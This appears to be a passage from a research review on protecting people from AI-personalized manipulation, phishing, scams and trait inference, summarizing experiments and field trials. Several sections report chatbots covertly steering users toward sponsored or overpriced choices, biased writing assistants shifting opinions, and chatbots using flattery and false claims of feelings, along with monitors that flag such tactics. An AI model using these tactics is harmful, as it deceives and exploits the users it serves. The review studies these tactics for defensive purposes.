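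The warning and labels roughly doubled people's score for detecting the promotion, from 17.9% to 35.1%. The score was the percentage of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero. The score stayed strangely low given that the sponsored books carried labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants did not connect a book's sponsorship with bias in the chatbot.

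After choosing, participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and about a third kept it. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again. In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. Someone who likes the sound of a novel can reasonably keep it even after learning why the chatbot praised it, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse on average than the rest.

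*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier and more direct example of people recognizing influence without resisting it. Some participants in its shopping experiment correctly identified that an assistant was steering them, but according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, they still frequently chose the product it was promoting.

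Influence can be harder to resist when it works through a person's own words. For *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) had 2,582 people write short essays, some with an AI tool that suggested how to continue. In the first experiment, the suggestions favored standardized testing. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that users ended up almost half a point closer to the position the tool favored, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The users who accepted none of the suggestions, about 30%, also shifted toward that position. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

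Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced and denied that the tool had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterward. Neither warning reduced the shift. This may be because people infer their opinions partly from what they have just written, and knowing that the tool was biased does not make the essay feel less like their own. The researchers have not tested this explanation against the alternatives.

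Information given afterward can work when it offers people something to replace the false claim. *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation* (van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 657 and 427 people, in which corrections after exposure to misinformation reduced its effects on attitudes and intentions most. Corrections before exposure had no significant effect. Williams-Ceci's participants learned only that their assistant had been biased, so they had to work out for themselves how far their opinion had moved.

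### Help during the conversation

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may need help at the moment the biased suggestion appears. The animated dog in the AI Watchdog experiment provides this help. It sits beside the chat window while a separate language model checks each exchange for manipulation. When the model detects a tactic, the dog barks, names the tactic and asks a question about what the chatbot just wrote. These warnings made people less likely to follow the chatbot's manipulative suggestions. The effect was especially clear for the overpriced hotel, which 50% of participants without the dog chose, compared with 13% of those with it.

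However, people with the dog flagged manipulative messages about as often as people without help (4.3% versus 3.7%). At least numerically, people who were briefed beforehand flagged more messages than people with the dog (about 10%) but changed their behavior less. People who scored better on a misinformation test also flagged more messages but were no less likely to follow the suggestions.

| Help | Manipulative messages flagged | Manipulative suggestions followed |
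|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the group with the dismissible warning differed significantly from the group with no help. But the briefed groups followed about 6 percentage points more of the suggestions than the group with the dismissible warning, which is well within the margin of error for groups of 30. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a warning during the conversation works better than preparation. It also doesn't show that the mandatory reply was counterproductive, although it gives designers no reason to add one.

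The experiment's measure of resistance is also a problem, because the manipulative messages often contained suggestions that someone might have accepted from an honest assistant. The 71.7% therefore includes people who simply liked the idea. The warning system also raised many false alarms. Among people with dismissible warnings, it gave an average of four alerts in the 18 turns that the researchers had scripted as neutral, although human coders found manipulation in only about 2% of such turns. Participants may therefore have become wary of the chatbot's advice in general. The study included ordinary choices that could have tested this, but its published comparisons cover only choices that followed manipulative messages.

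Smith and colleagues' interface also labels tactics during a conversation, and it had a moderate effect on people's beliefs. Salvi's "Sponsored" labels also appeared at the right moment but had little effect. The most obvious difference is the information in the labels. "Sponsored" indicates that someone has paid, whereas a note that the chatbot has praised one hotel for several sentences and dismissed the other in one gives the user something to check. No study has directly compared these two kinds of label.

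### Why recognition may not protect

A good fit can be a sound reason to accept an offer. Someone high in openness likes novelty, and an ad that promises novelty does not become less attractive when she learns why she is seeing it. The popup's wording, "tailored to appeal to you," could also introduce a shop's recommendations, and Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants may have taken the popup as confirmation that the ad suited them.

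If an ad is honest, a reader may be right to ignore a warning that it was targeted. After Study 1, Carrella and colleagues removed ads about government recommendations, such as COVID-19 measures, because a popup might have cast doubt on sound scientific advice. Their system could detect that a message matched someone's personality, but not whether it exploited that person. Sagarin's students had a rule for telling misleading ads from honest ones. A warning about targeting gives people no such rule, so there is little reason to expect it to improve their judgment.

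People can also recognize an attempt at influence without knowing what they would have decided otherwise. The person choosing a hotel still has to compare prices and ratings, just as people trained to spot emotional language needed a reminder to consider accuracy. This comparison takes effort, which she can avoid by accepting the friendly chatbot's answer.

Some tactics remain pleasant after people notice them. In the AI Watchdog experiment, participants flagged the chatbot's claims to have human memories or feelings more often than any other tactic (14.0%), but still followed 73.3% of the suggestions that came with them. They flagged only 4.0% of its flattery and followed 77.0% of the suggestions that came with it. A compliment based on a person's real interests would probably be even harder to object to, since part of it would be true.

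A demonstration that ends by telling people "this message was made for you" may therefore leave them unsure how to use that information. It could instead have them practice asking who benefits if they agree and what they would choose if they had never seen the message. Carrella and colleagues propose combining their popup with the personality exercise, which would show whether people who are better at spotting targeting are also less influenced by it. The test would also need to include some honest tailored offers that are worth accepting.

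## What phishing and scam training achieves

Many employers show their staff that they can be fooled, as Sagarin showed his students. They send out fake phishing emails, tell everyone who clicks that the email was a test, and record whether the same people click on later ones. Staff know that such tests happen but not when, so the trials measure what people do in a working inbox rather than what they say they would do. Some trials include more than 10,000 people, enough to detect small effects. This makes phishing training the best behavioral evidence on whether such demonstrations protect people later.

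Most of the evidence is discouraging. In the large randomized trials, phishing training reduced mistakes slightly, made no measurable difference, or increased them. Training against consumer scams has produced better results, but mostly on tests where people knew they were looking for scams.

### How embedded training works

In embedded training, an employee who falls for a simulated phishing email sees a lesson at that moment. The employer, or a security company it pays, writes an email that imitates a real attack, such as a notice about a shared document, and sets the spam filters to let it through. If an employee clicks the link, the browser opens a page that explains the email was a test and points out the warning signs. In some programs, the page appears only if the employee also enters a password. Employees who ignore or report the email see no lesson. Weeks later, the employer sends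 a different email and counts the clicks again.

According to *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, Kumaraguru and colleagues proposed this method in 2007. They reasoned that people learn best when they get immediate feedback on a real decision. In the laboratory, volunteers who trained this way got better at spotting phishing.

Judging the method in a workplace is harder because a click determines who gets the lesson. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analyzed 17 fake emails that a research university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email, and so saw a lesson, clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for everyone else. Much of this gap arises because some people click more readily than others. After adjusting for that, Hydari and colleagues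 estimate that a click and its lesson together raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so we can't tell from the data whether people would have done better or worse without one. A fair test would have to withhold the lesson from some of the people who click.

### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Ho and colleagues compared employees who got phishing training with a control group that didn't. UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organization, randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each person one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023, using ten different emails. In the control group, employees who clicked saw an error page that didn't mention phishing. In the other four groups, they got a lesson, either a page to read or an interactive exercise with questions. Some lessons gave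 general advice, while others discussed the email the person had just clicked on.

The staff also had to take an online security course every year, with videos and quizzes that dealt largely with phishing and similar tricks. People took it at different times, and Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently they had taken it and how often they clicked. People who had last taken it more than a year earlier did about as well as those who had completed it within the past month. Because everyone had taken the course at some point, this comparison could not detect a benefit that never faded, but earlier studies found that security knowledge fades within months.

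Embedded training did slightly better. Averaged over the ten emails, 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the groups that got lessons. The difference of about 1.7 points was statistically significant, but it was small compared with the differences between emails:

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, average of training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
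| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

By the end, 56% of the staff had clicked at least once, including hundreds who avoided the first seven emails but fell for the eighth.

The 1.7-point figure probably understates how much a lesson helped those who saw one. It is an average over everyone in the training groups, and staff saw a lesson only after clicking, which most had not yet done when a given email arrived. The share who had clicked at least once rose steadily from 9.7% in the first month to 56% in the eighth, so it averaged about 30% before the later emails. If the whole difference came from those people, the lessons lowered their click rate by roughly 5 or 6 points. This rough estimate suggests that part of the problem is who the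 training reaches.

People also spent little time on the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people formally completed only 24%. They completed repeat lessons about as often as first lessons, so boredom with the program doesn't explain the low completion rate. Ho and colleagues think people treat security as secondary to the work they are trying to do.

People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who got one but did not finish it. Interactive lessons may work, or careful people may be more likely to finish them. Ho and colleagues consider the second explanation insufficient, because people who finished a lesson they only had to read showed no such advantage. But people could finish a reading lesson just by reaching a button at the bottom of the page, whereas they had to answer every question to finish the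 interactive one, so finishing it may have been a much better sign of a careful person. Telling the two explanations apart would require getting a random selection of people to finish the interactive lesson.

### When the lesson made things worse

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a longer trial at a company with businesses in logistics, finance and transport. Over 15 months, more than 14,000 employees received eight fake emails each. Employees failed if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. For half of them, failing opened a page that explained the test and offered an optional video and quizzes. The other half saw no page. The half with the page failed 2,730 times, 27% more than the 2,155 failures in the half without it. About the same number of people in each half failed just once, so the difference came from people who failed repeatedly,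 which the page was meant to prevent.

A survey afterward suggested a reason. Of the respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought a security system had just blocked a real attack. A staged demonstration could also leave people feeling safe, since they watch an attack succeed and nothing bad happens.

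The same trial also tested warning banners above the fake emails. Employees without a banner clicked 3,964 times, those with a short warning 1,427 times, and those with a more detailed warning 1,289 times. The banners had a far larger effect than any lesson in these trials. However, the company put the experimental banners only on its fake emails, so employees never saw one on an honest message. A real filter flags some honest messages by mistake, and people may learn to ignore its warnings.

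### A lesson or a reminder?

In a second study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the lesson's content from the effect of the reminder that comes with it. They sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees over about six weeks. In one group, employees who entered a password got the usual lesson. In another, they got no lesson, but an email the next morning warned them that a second failure would mean compulsory training. In the control group, they never found out that they had failed.

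Of the people in the control group who failed at least once, 7.9% failed all three tests, compared with 0.7% of those who got the lesson and 1.5% of those who got the warning. These percentages represent only ten, one and two people, respectively. But the warning also did at least as well as the lesson on clicks, which involved more people. Of those who got the warning, 6.6% clicked on all three emails, compared with 12.6% of those who got the lesson.

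Lain and colleagues conclude that training works by reminding people of the threat, and that its content adds little. In interviews, even employees who had failed at least two tests said they had learned nothing new from the lesson. The comparison is imperfect because the warning email also went to the employee's manager, which adds pressure to the reminder. Still, it shows that people can improve without being taught anything. Sending the lesson a day later worked as well as showing it immediately, and rewarding people with chocolate for reporting phishing did not make them better at avoiding it.

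If lessons work mainly as reminders, that may also explain why Lain's team got conflicting results in its two studies. In the six-week study, the next test came while people still remembered the last one. In the 15-month study, the emails were about two months apart on average, so the reminder had more time to wear off, while any false sense of security may have lasted.

### Training everyone in advance

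Embedded training reaches only people who fail a simulated phishing test. A demonstration would normally reach everyone in the room, so it is closer to the training that Rozema and Davis (2025) tested in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*. They studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. About half took a compulsory course with video lectures and a quiz. Nearly all the others took the same course and then practiced picking out the suspicious details in sample emails. A control group of 462 took the course only after the study. Within three months, everyone received one fake email.

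The click rate was 10.6% after the lectures, 10.4% after the lectures and exercises, and 9.8% without training. The groups also reported the email at similar rates. The control group is too small to prove that training doesn't work, though Rozema and Davis take the results as confirmation that it doesn't. The margin of error on the difference in click rates is nearly 3 percentage points in either direction, so training could have lowered clicks by as much as it did in San Diego without the study detecting it.

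The difficulty of the email affected click rates more than the training did. Rozema and Davis rated each email on a scale from the US standards agency NIST, based on how many visible mistakes the email contained and how well it fit the recipient's work. People clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails and 15.0% of the hard ones.

The study also contains a more hopeful result, which its authors play down. In their analysis, training did 9 to 10 points better on hard emails than on easy ones, partly because trained employees seem to have clicked on easy ones more often than untrained employees did. They say the effect of training did not depend significantly on difficulty, but their p-value for clicks is 0.014, well below the usual cutoff of 0.05. If the difference is real, training may help most against the well-tailored messages that AI systems can now write cheaply. But probably fewer than 200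 people in the control group received a hard email, so chance could easily have exaggerated the difference.

*Does Phishing Training Work?*, a 2025 poster on a study of about 4,000 people at an American financial technology company, announced that interactive training had raised reporting of phishing emails by 37% compared with no training. In the full paper, the reporting rate rose from 8.9% to 9.9%, an increase of about 11% that was not statistically significant.

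### Why some studies look better

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most encouraging recent results. The study followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies under the same ownership for twelve months. Anyone who failed a simulated phishing test had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

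The study had no untrained group, so it can't show that the training caused the fall in failures. Nobody received the same email twice, and the emails' success rates ranged from 0% to 36%. If the most convincing emails happened to go out early, failures would have dropped even if nobody had learned anything. The employees also took other security courses during the year and may have become used to monthly tests.

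Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who failed once never failed again, which they attribute to the immediate feedback. But most people would not have failed again anyway. About 5.1% of all the emails succeeded. At that rate, someone who failed on the fifth of ten emails would have had a 77% chance of not falling for any of the remaining five, even if they had learned nothing.

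Training looks more effective in laboratory studies for other reasons. Volunteers have agreed to spend time on security, and in one study Ho and colleagues describe, they spent 15 minutes on training that an employee might close within seconds. Researchers then often test volunteers with a quiz or a set of emails to sort, so the volunteers know some of the messages are fake. Many studies also test people soon after the training, when any reminder would still be fresh.

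A meta-analysis by Bullee and Junger (2020) covers a wider range of defenses against people who use deception to get information or access. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) reports that the meta-analysis found awareness campaigns generally less effective than interactive, targeted training. This is consistent with the workplace trials, since training can work better than an awareness campaign and still prevent few clicks.

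| Workplace study | Training | Group without training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Lesson after a click | About a fifth of 19,789 people | 1.7 points fewer clicks |
| Lain and colleagues, 15 months | Optional lesson after a failure | Half of more than 14,000 people | 27% more failures |
| Lain and colleagues, six weeks | Lesson after a failure | 510 people | Fewer people failed all three tests |
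| Rozema and Davis | Compulsory course for everyone | 462 people | No significant difference |
| Tóth and colleagues | Compulsory course after a failure | None | Failures fell from 8.5% to 4.2% |

### Teaching people to spot scams

Employers can test their staff without asking permission each time. Researchers who study consumer scams can't easily do this with the general public, so they rely more on staged examples. Roy and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Prenzler that found few rigorous real-world evaluations of fraud prevention. They also mention trials by Burke and colleagues (2022), in which education about financial fraud had some positive effects.

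ShieldUp! is a mobile game that applies psychological inoculation to scams common in India, such as fake job offers and fake customer service calls. Players make choices as a scam unfolds, and the game then explains the scammer's tactic, such as false urgency or a small request that leads to larger ones. Roy and colleagues based the scenarios on 31 accounts of real scams, but the game, like the YouTube videos, teaches recurring tactics.

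A study tested the game ShieldUp! on 3,000 people in India. One group played it for about 15 minutes, another watched awareness videos and read safety tips for about 10 minutes, and a third played an unrelated game. Before and afterward, everyone judged interactive mock-ups of five scams and five genuine offers. ShieldUp! players recognized more scams than either other group, and the improvement was still present 21 days later.

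The test included genuine offers, so it could also measure misplaced suspicion. Right after the training, both the game players and the video watchers became more suspicious of some genuine offers, including cashback rewards and shopping discounts. Some of the immediate gain in spotting scams may have come from this greater general suspicion. After 21 days, the extra suspicion had disappeared but the gain remained, which is consistent with people having learned to tell scams from genuine offers.

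However, Roy and colleagues did not retest the people who had played the unrelated game. Everyone who took the third test had already seen two similar sets of scams, and this practice might have improved their scores or made them more comfortable with the genuine offers. The test also lacked the pressure of a real scam, such as a frightening call about a blocked bank account.

*ImmuniFraug* comes closer to reproducing that pressure. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a Chinese language model play ten types of scammer, including a fake police officer, an online romantic partner and an acquaintance in trouble. The scammer has a face and a voice, adapts to what the user says, and tries another form of persuasion if the user hesitates. After about five exchanges, or earlier if the user sees through the scam or quits, the system reviews the conversation, explains how the scammer built trust,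 and asks the user to reflect on their choices.

The researchers compared the simulated scammer with an official article and a real case about the same type of scam. Of the 846 Chinese undergraduates who finished the study, those who had talked to the scammer scored slightly higher on a test of fraud awareness immediately afterward (d = 0.15). But they rated themselves highly on scales from 1 to 5, averaging 4.34 for their ability to detect deception and 4.54 for their intention to protect themselves.

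The contrast between the tested gain and the self-ratings calls for caution, because the students may have become much more confident but only slightly better informed. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether the students could resist a real scammer. However, 92% of the students had already had some anti-fraud education, which left less to teach. The small gain may also partly reflect who stayed in the study. The final groups contained 391 people who used the simulation and 455 who read the article. If the researchers assigned people evenly, more of them dropped out of the simulation, and those who stayed may have been more interested in the subject.

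### What transfers to AI-personalized manipulation

The phishing trials suggest that showing people they are vulnerable helps them less in ordinary life than it did in Sagarin's experiments. Sagarin's students had to listen to the explanation, while most employees closed the web page that contained it. A live demonstration can hold people's attention much better than a web page that interrupts their work. But attention alone may not be enough, because the compulsory courses in San Diego and at the financial technology company had no clear benefit, even though people had to sit through them. If training helps mostly by reminding people of the threat, a short prompt every few weeks may protect them better than one memorable session.

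These results also cast doubt on whether people who have fallen for a trick will recognize it next time. Hydari and colleagues coded the tactics in each fake email, such as urgency or an appeal to authority. A previous click raised the chance of clicking again by about 4 points if the next email used none of the same tactics, and by about 11 points if it used exactly the same ones. People were especially likely to fall for the same tactic again, even though they had received a lesson right after their mistake. Someone who learns in a demonstration that they respond to flattery may well keep responding to it.

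Some lessons seem to have worked better than others. In Hydari and colleagues' data, the extra clicking almost disappeared after lessons that discussed emotions or mental shortcuts and also urged people to report suspicious emails. Lessons that marked the warning signs in the email itself did slightly worse than those that didn't. The university used only 17 lessons and did not assign them at random, so other differences between the campaigns could explain the pattern. But the first result fits the idea that people need a simple action to take. A demonstration could easily include one, for example by having people practice calling the supposed sender on a number they already have.

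The most successful fake emails support the earlier conclusion that a message doesn't need private facts to be dangerous. The vacation email in San Diego fooled almost a third of its recipients because it was about something nearly every employee cares about, and training made almost no difference to its success rate. Personal details can still help. The most successful email in the study by Tóth and colleagues addressed recipients by name and looked like a notification from software they used at work. It fooled 36% of its recipients, although it went to only two of the study's 30 groups. None of these trials tested training against emails that an AI system had written for a particular person. Rozema and Davis leave that question to future research, but they point out that AI can remove the poor grammar that people have learned to look for.

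People can also follow a simple rule against phishing, of the kind Sagarin's students learned, such as never entering a password after following a link. Ho and colleagues go further and recommend technology, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. These tools protect people even when an email has fooled them. No tool can check in the same way whether a chatbot's advice about a marriage serves the user or the company that runs the chatbot.

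The trials also provide little evidence about how training affects trust in honest messages. They did not compare how trained and untrained employees treated genuine email, so an employee who stopped clicking on links altogether would have counted as a success.

Companies can also use employees' reports to detect attacks, a defense that individuals lack. In the 15-month trial, about 10% of the employees who reported a fake email did so within five minutes, and Lain and colleagues calculated that a company could detect a mass attack from such reports almost immediately. One employee's report can therefore protect hundreds of less careful colleagues. This works only because many people receive the same email, so it offers no protection against a message that only its target sees.

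## Privacy nudges and what people disclose

A demonstration could also protect people who never learn to recognize or resist a tailored message. Someone who has seen what an AI system can infer about her may then share less, which would leave a manipulator with less information for tailoring messages to her.

Researchers have spent more than a decade testing ways to get people to disclose less, mostly through small changes to apps and websites. People change their privacy settings when a prompt reaches them at a convenient moment, and the new settings stay in effect. People are much worse at keeping revealing clues out of what they write, even when they know which trait they are trying to hide.

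### How privacy nudges work

Some privacy nudges provide information, such as how often an app has checked a phone's location. Others show a warning just as someone is about to share something. Nudges can also set a default, which determines what happens if the user does nothing, or add friction, a short delay or extra step that gives people a chance to reconsider.

*Privacy nudges for disclosure of personal information* (Ioannou, Tussyadiah and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 78 papers on nudges meant to raise or lower disclosure, and pooled the results of 54. The average effect was g = 0.32, where g is a version of d that corrects for small samples. Results varied widely, and about 89% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Some studies measured only what people said they would disclose.

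Nudges that encouraged disclosure also worked better than nudges that discouraged it, so 0.32 probably overstates the effect of a protective nudge. A company that wants more data can use the same methods to encourage disclosure.

### Settings last longer than attention

Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015), in *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, followed 23 Android users for 22 days. For the first week, they only recorded which apps collected data. They then gave participants a permission manager, a tool for blocking an app's access to information such as location or contacts. For the last eight days, they also sent participants a daily alert with the number of times apps had accessed one kind of data and the names of three of those apps.

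With the tool alone, 15 people blocked 272 permissions, but interest faded quickly. On the tenth day 39% of participants opened the tool, and four days later only 4% did. The alerts revived interest. Sixteen people blocked another 122 permissions, 95 of them in direct response to an alert, and five of the 16 had blocked nothing before. One man learned that apps had accessed his data 4,182 times and said he felt followed by his own phone. He deleted a weather app that had been checking his location.

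The second alert about the same kind of data led people to open the permission manager in 11 of 41 cases, compared with 23 of 41 for the first. Almuhimedi and colleagues suggest that repeating an alert within days may be pointless because people's preferences have not changed. But the first alerts covered at least two weeks of data collection and the second covered only four days, so the second alerts reported smaller numbers. People were more likely to act when the numbers were high, which may explain part of the drop.

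Participants restored only seven of the permissions they had blocked, usually because an app had stopped working properly. The other blocks stayed in place after the alerts that prompted them, at least until the study ended. We don't know whether people kept checking their permissions once the alerts stopped, because the researchers did not follow them any further and no group kept the tool without alerts for the final week.

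This kind of protection needs only one decision, whereas people must decide what to disclose each time they write to a chatbot or post online. A warning can lose its effect quickly. Almuhimedi and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Adjerid and colleagues in which a 15-second delay between a privacy notice and the choice it concerned was enough to undermine the notice. Someone who attends a demonstration may not write anything revealing until days later.

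Posting on Facebook is an example of these repeated decisions. *Facebook Regrets to Privacy Nudges* describes a user who posted a complaint about a frustrating job interview and realized, on pressing "share," that former employers would see it. Wang, Leon and colleagues, in *Privacy Nudges for Social Media*, designed three nudges to prevent such regrets. One showed the profile pictures of five randomly chosen people who would be able to see the post. Another gave users ten seconds to cancel, and a third added a notice when a post sounded negative.

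After an exploratory three-week trial with 21 people, a six-week trial with 28 people found that reminding Facebook users who might see a post could prevent unintended disclosures without much bother. People found a delay before posting both helpful and annoying. The reminder suits posts that would embarrass people in front of someone they know. It is less useful against a manipulator who collects the post years later, because Facebook cannot show the user that person's picture in advance.

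### Hiding a trait from a language model

To hide a trait from a language model, people have to notice which of their words reveal it. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can do this in *Beyond PII*. PII is personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers, and the title refers to everything else that can reveal who someone is.

The researchers showed each of 240 American adults four short comments from a synthetic dataset. Each comment allowed a model to infer one of eight traits, such as age, income or occupation. Participants first rated how likely a model was to infer each trait. The researchers then revealed the right answer and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer that trait but the meaning stayed the same.

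Participants identified the right trait 48% of the time. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Only 8% got all four comments right, while 14% got none.

Wang, Taft and colleagues put the chance level at 40%, because two of the five possible answers ("likely" and "very likely") counted as a yes. However, someone who guessed at random but avoided the middle answer would be right half the time, so participants' 48% may be no better than guessing. Participants did show some discernment, though not much, on a second score that also gave credit for ruling out traits a model could not infer. They averaged 0.58 on it, which implies that they correctly ruled out about 68% of those traits.

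Rewriting was harder. When the researchers ran a model on the rewritten comments, only 28% of participants' versions hid the trait, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Rescriber, a tool that finds personal information in a message and offers to remove it, succeeded with 24% when it replaced the information with a label and 12% when it used a more general term. Rescriber's figures overstate its success rate because they exclude the 22% of comments in which it found nothing to change.

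The successful rewrites removed the clue itself, while many of the failures only changed the wording around it:

| Trait | Original clue | Replacement | Who rewrote it | Trait hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Jerusalem | Shakshuka | "Tomato and egg dish" | Participant | Yes |
| Has an MBA | "MBA" | "My degree" | Participant | Yes |
| Taxi driver | Driving people around | Giving people rides | Participant | No |
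| Married | "My wife" | "A family member" | Rescriber | No |
| Lives in Munich | The ghost in Munich's Residenz | The ghost of "a famous palace" | ChatGPT | No |
| Lives in Munich | The ghost in Munich's Residenz | "The local ghost story spot" | Participant | Yes |

Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least successful. Deleting the clue, making it more general or making it vague all worked better. The researchers studied strategies in only 124 rewrites, chosen to include similar numbers of successes and failures, so the ranking is more informative than the exact success rates.

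The researchers told participants which trait to hide, an advantage people don't have in daily life. Participants also had to hide it only once. If a person's posts contain three separate clues to the same trait, and she has a 28% chance of disguising each, she will disguise all three about 2% of the time. With ChatGPT's 50% success rate, that would rise to 12.5%. Using ChatGPT also means giving the original text to the company that runs it, which defeats the purpose if she wants to hide the trait from that company. A model that runs on her own device would avoid this.

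However, the participants had no practice. A demonstration could let people edit one of their own posts and run the model again to see whether its prediction changes. They would quickly learn that rephrasing doesn't help. Nobody has tested whether this practice would make people better at hiding traits in later posts.

### A warning inside the chatbot

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes a study of a warning placed where people type. Ten computer science students used a copy of ChatGPT for everyday tasks, such as summarizing emails and searching a housing contract. The researchers had put invented personal details in these documents and did not tell the students that the study was about privacy.

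In the first session, the ten students used the chatbot without any warnings. Eight showed no sign of thinking about privacy and shared most of the planted details. One left out some details at first but soon stopped doing so, and another hardly used the chatbot. None of the ten masked any information or opened the privacy settings.

A few days later, the students did similar tasks with a privacy panel. When they tried to send a message that contained a name, address, social security number or similar identifier, the panel held it back and highlighted the details. Students could replace each detail with a label, a fake value or, in some cases, a more general version, or they could send the message unchanged. This time three students masked everything the panel flagged, five masked some of it and two masked nothing.

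Students protected the details the panel pointed out but mostly left other sensitive details alone. By design, the panel omitted some, including bank account and insurance numbers, although a note warned that its list might be incomplete. Only one student looked for omitted details. Four others noticed some or suspected they were there, but did nothing about them.

*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a second paper by the same researchers, reports what the students said about privacy. Before the first session, all ten said that people can protect sensitive information by keeping it out of the chat, but most of them then pasted it in.

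At least a week after using the panel, all ten students named masking as a way to protect information, compared with three beforehand. Seven said the study had made them think more about privacy or become more careful. The students' views on why privacy matters had barely changed, perhaps because only two had opened the panel's explanations.

Students therefore still knew about masking at least a week after the panel was gone. We can't tell whether they kept doing it, because the researchers never observed them using a chatbot after removing the panel. Students also always did the session without the panel first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from guessing what the study was about.

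### Why concerned people still share

Hadi Nezhad and colleagues call the students' behavior an example of the privacy paradox, in which people say they value privacy but act as if they don't. This paradox is a good reason not to rely on the intentions to be careful that participants expressed after *The Neighborhood*.

Svirsky (2025) discusses the two simplest explanations for why people say they value privacy but still give up their data. They may care less than they say, or they may not know how much they give away or how to stop it. In his experiment, survey participants could earn more by sharing their Facebook profile with the person running the survey. Even people willing to pay for privacy could "close their eyes" and give up their data for little money. More information about the risk may not help these people, because they can avoid thinking about it when they choose.

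The students' comments suggest more ordinary reasons. Some kept real names in their messages because they wanted a useful summary. One said he would not normally mask anything but did so because the panel made it easy. Others may think protection is futile, an attitude researchers call privacy cynicism.

The students' behavior is weaker evidence of a paradox than it looks, though, because the details were invented, and sending a fictional person's social security number to a chatbot harms nobody. One student said she was more careful with her own contact details than with other people's, but another felt the opposite.

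Giving people control over their data can make them less cautious. When Facebook introduced more detailed privacy controls in December 2009, its users began posting more on walls and sending fewer private messages, according to *Assessing the impact of granular controls* (2016). Tucker (2011), in *Social Networks Personalized Advertising and Privacy Controls*, studied a nonprofit that happened to be testing Facebook ads when Facebook gave users more control over their personal information. After the change, the nonprofit's personalized ads were more than twice as effective at attracting people to its page, although it had not changed how it targeted them. Both studies compare behavior before and after a change at Facebook, so other events at the time may have contributed.

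One of the ten students behaved similarly. After he turned off the chatbot's memory and stopped the company from using his chats to train models, he stopped masking anything. A demonstration that ends with people adjusting their settings should therefore explain what those settings don't protect.

### What people cannot withhold

Even a careful person can't remove every clue. The comment about shakshuka seems harmless, and someone who deleted everything that might hint at her birthplace, age or income would have little left to say. Tools like the chatbot panel do not solve this, because they look for explicit identifiers.

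Other people also disclose information about her. The students pasted emails and contracts that named several people, none of whom could object. Deleting her own posts would not remove her name from a colleague's contact list or a conference program.

Users find it hardest to withhold information from the chatbot that is manipulating them. Before the study, one of the ten students said that when she felt overwhelmed, she wrote ChatGPT long accounts of her worries, including fears she would find hard to share with a close friend. The panel could have masked the names in such a message but would have left the fears, which would be more useful to a manipulator than the names. Someone who wants advice about her marriage has to describe it, and she may reveal more each day, as people did in the five-day chatbot experiment.

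Withholding personal information also leaves much of the threat in place, because generic messages work too. It helps more against scams than against open persuasion, where personal data makes messages only a little more persuasive. It also can't replace the ability to question what a chatbot says.

### Training people or changing defaults

A protective default helps even people who never attend a demonstration or who forget it. When Almuhimedi and colleagues ran their study, an iPhone app needed the user's permission to see her location or contacts, while Android users had to grant every permission an app requested in order to install it. An iPhone user who ignored privacy therefore started out better protected than an Android user who gave it a little thought.

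ChatGPT has the opposite default, and the company trains its models on people's chats unless they opt out. When the panel made this setting easy to find, four of the students opted out and five kept the default. One of the five had said she would opt out, but changed her mind after reading the company's description, which emphasizes the benefits of sharing.

Ioannou and colleagues found no evidence that defaults change disclosure more than information or other nudges do. However, their analysis combined very different studies. It also didn't compare how long the effects lasted, and the main argument for defaults is that their effects last.

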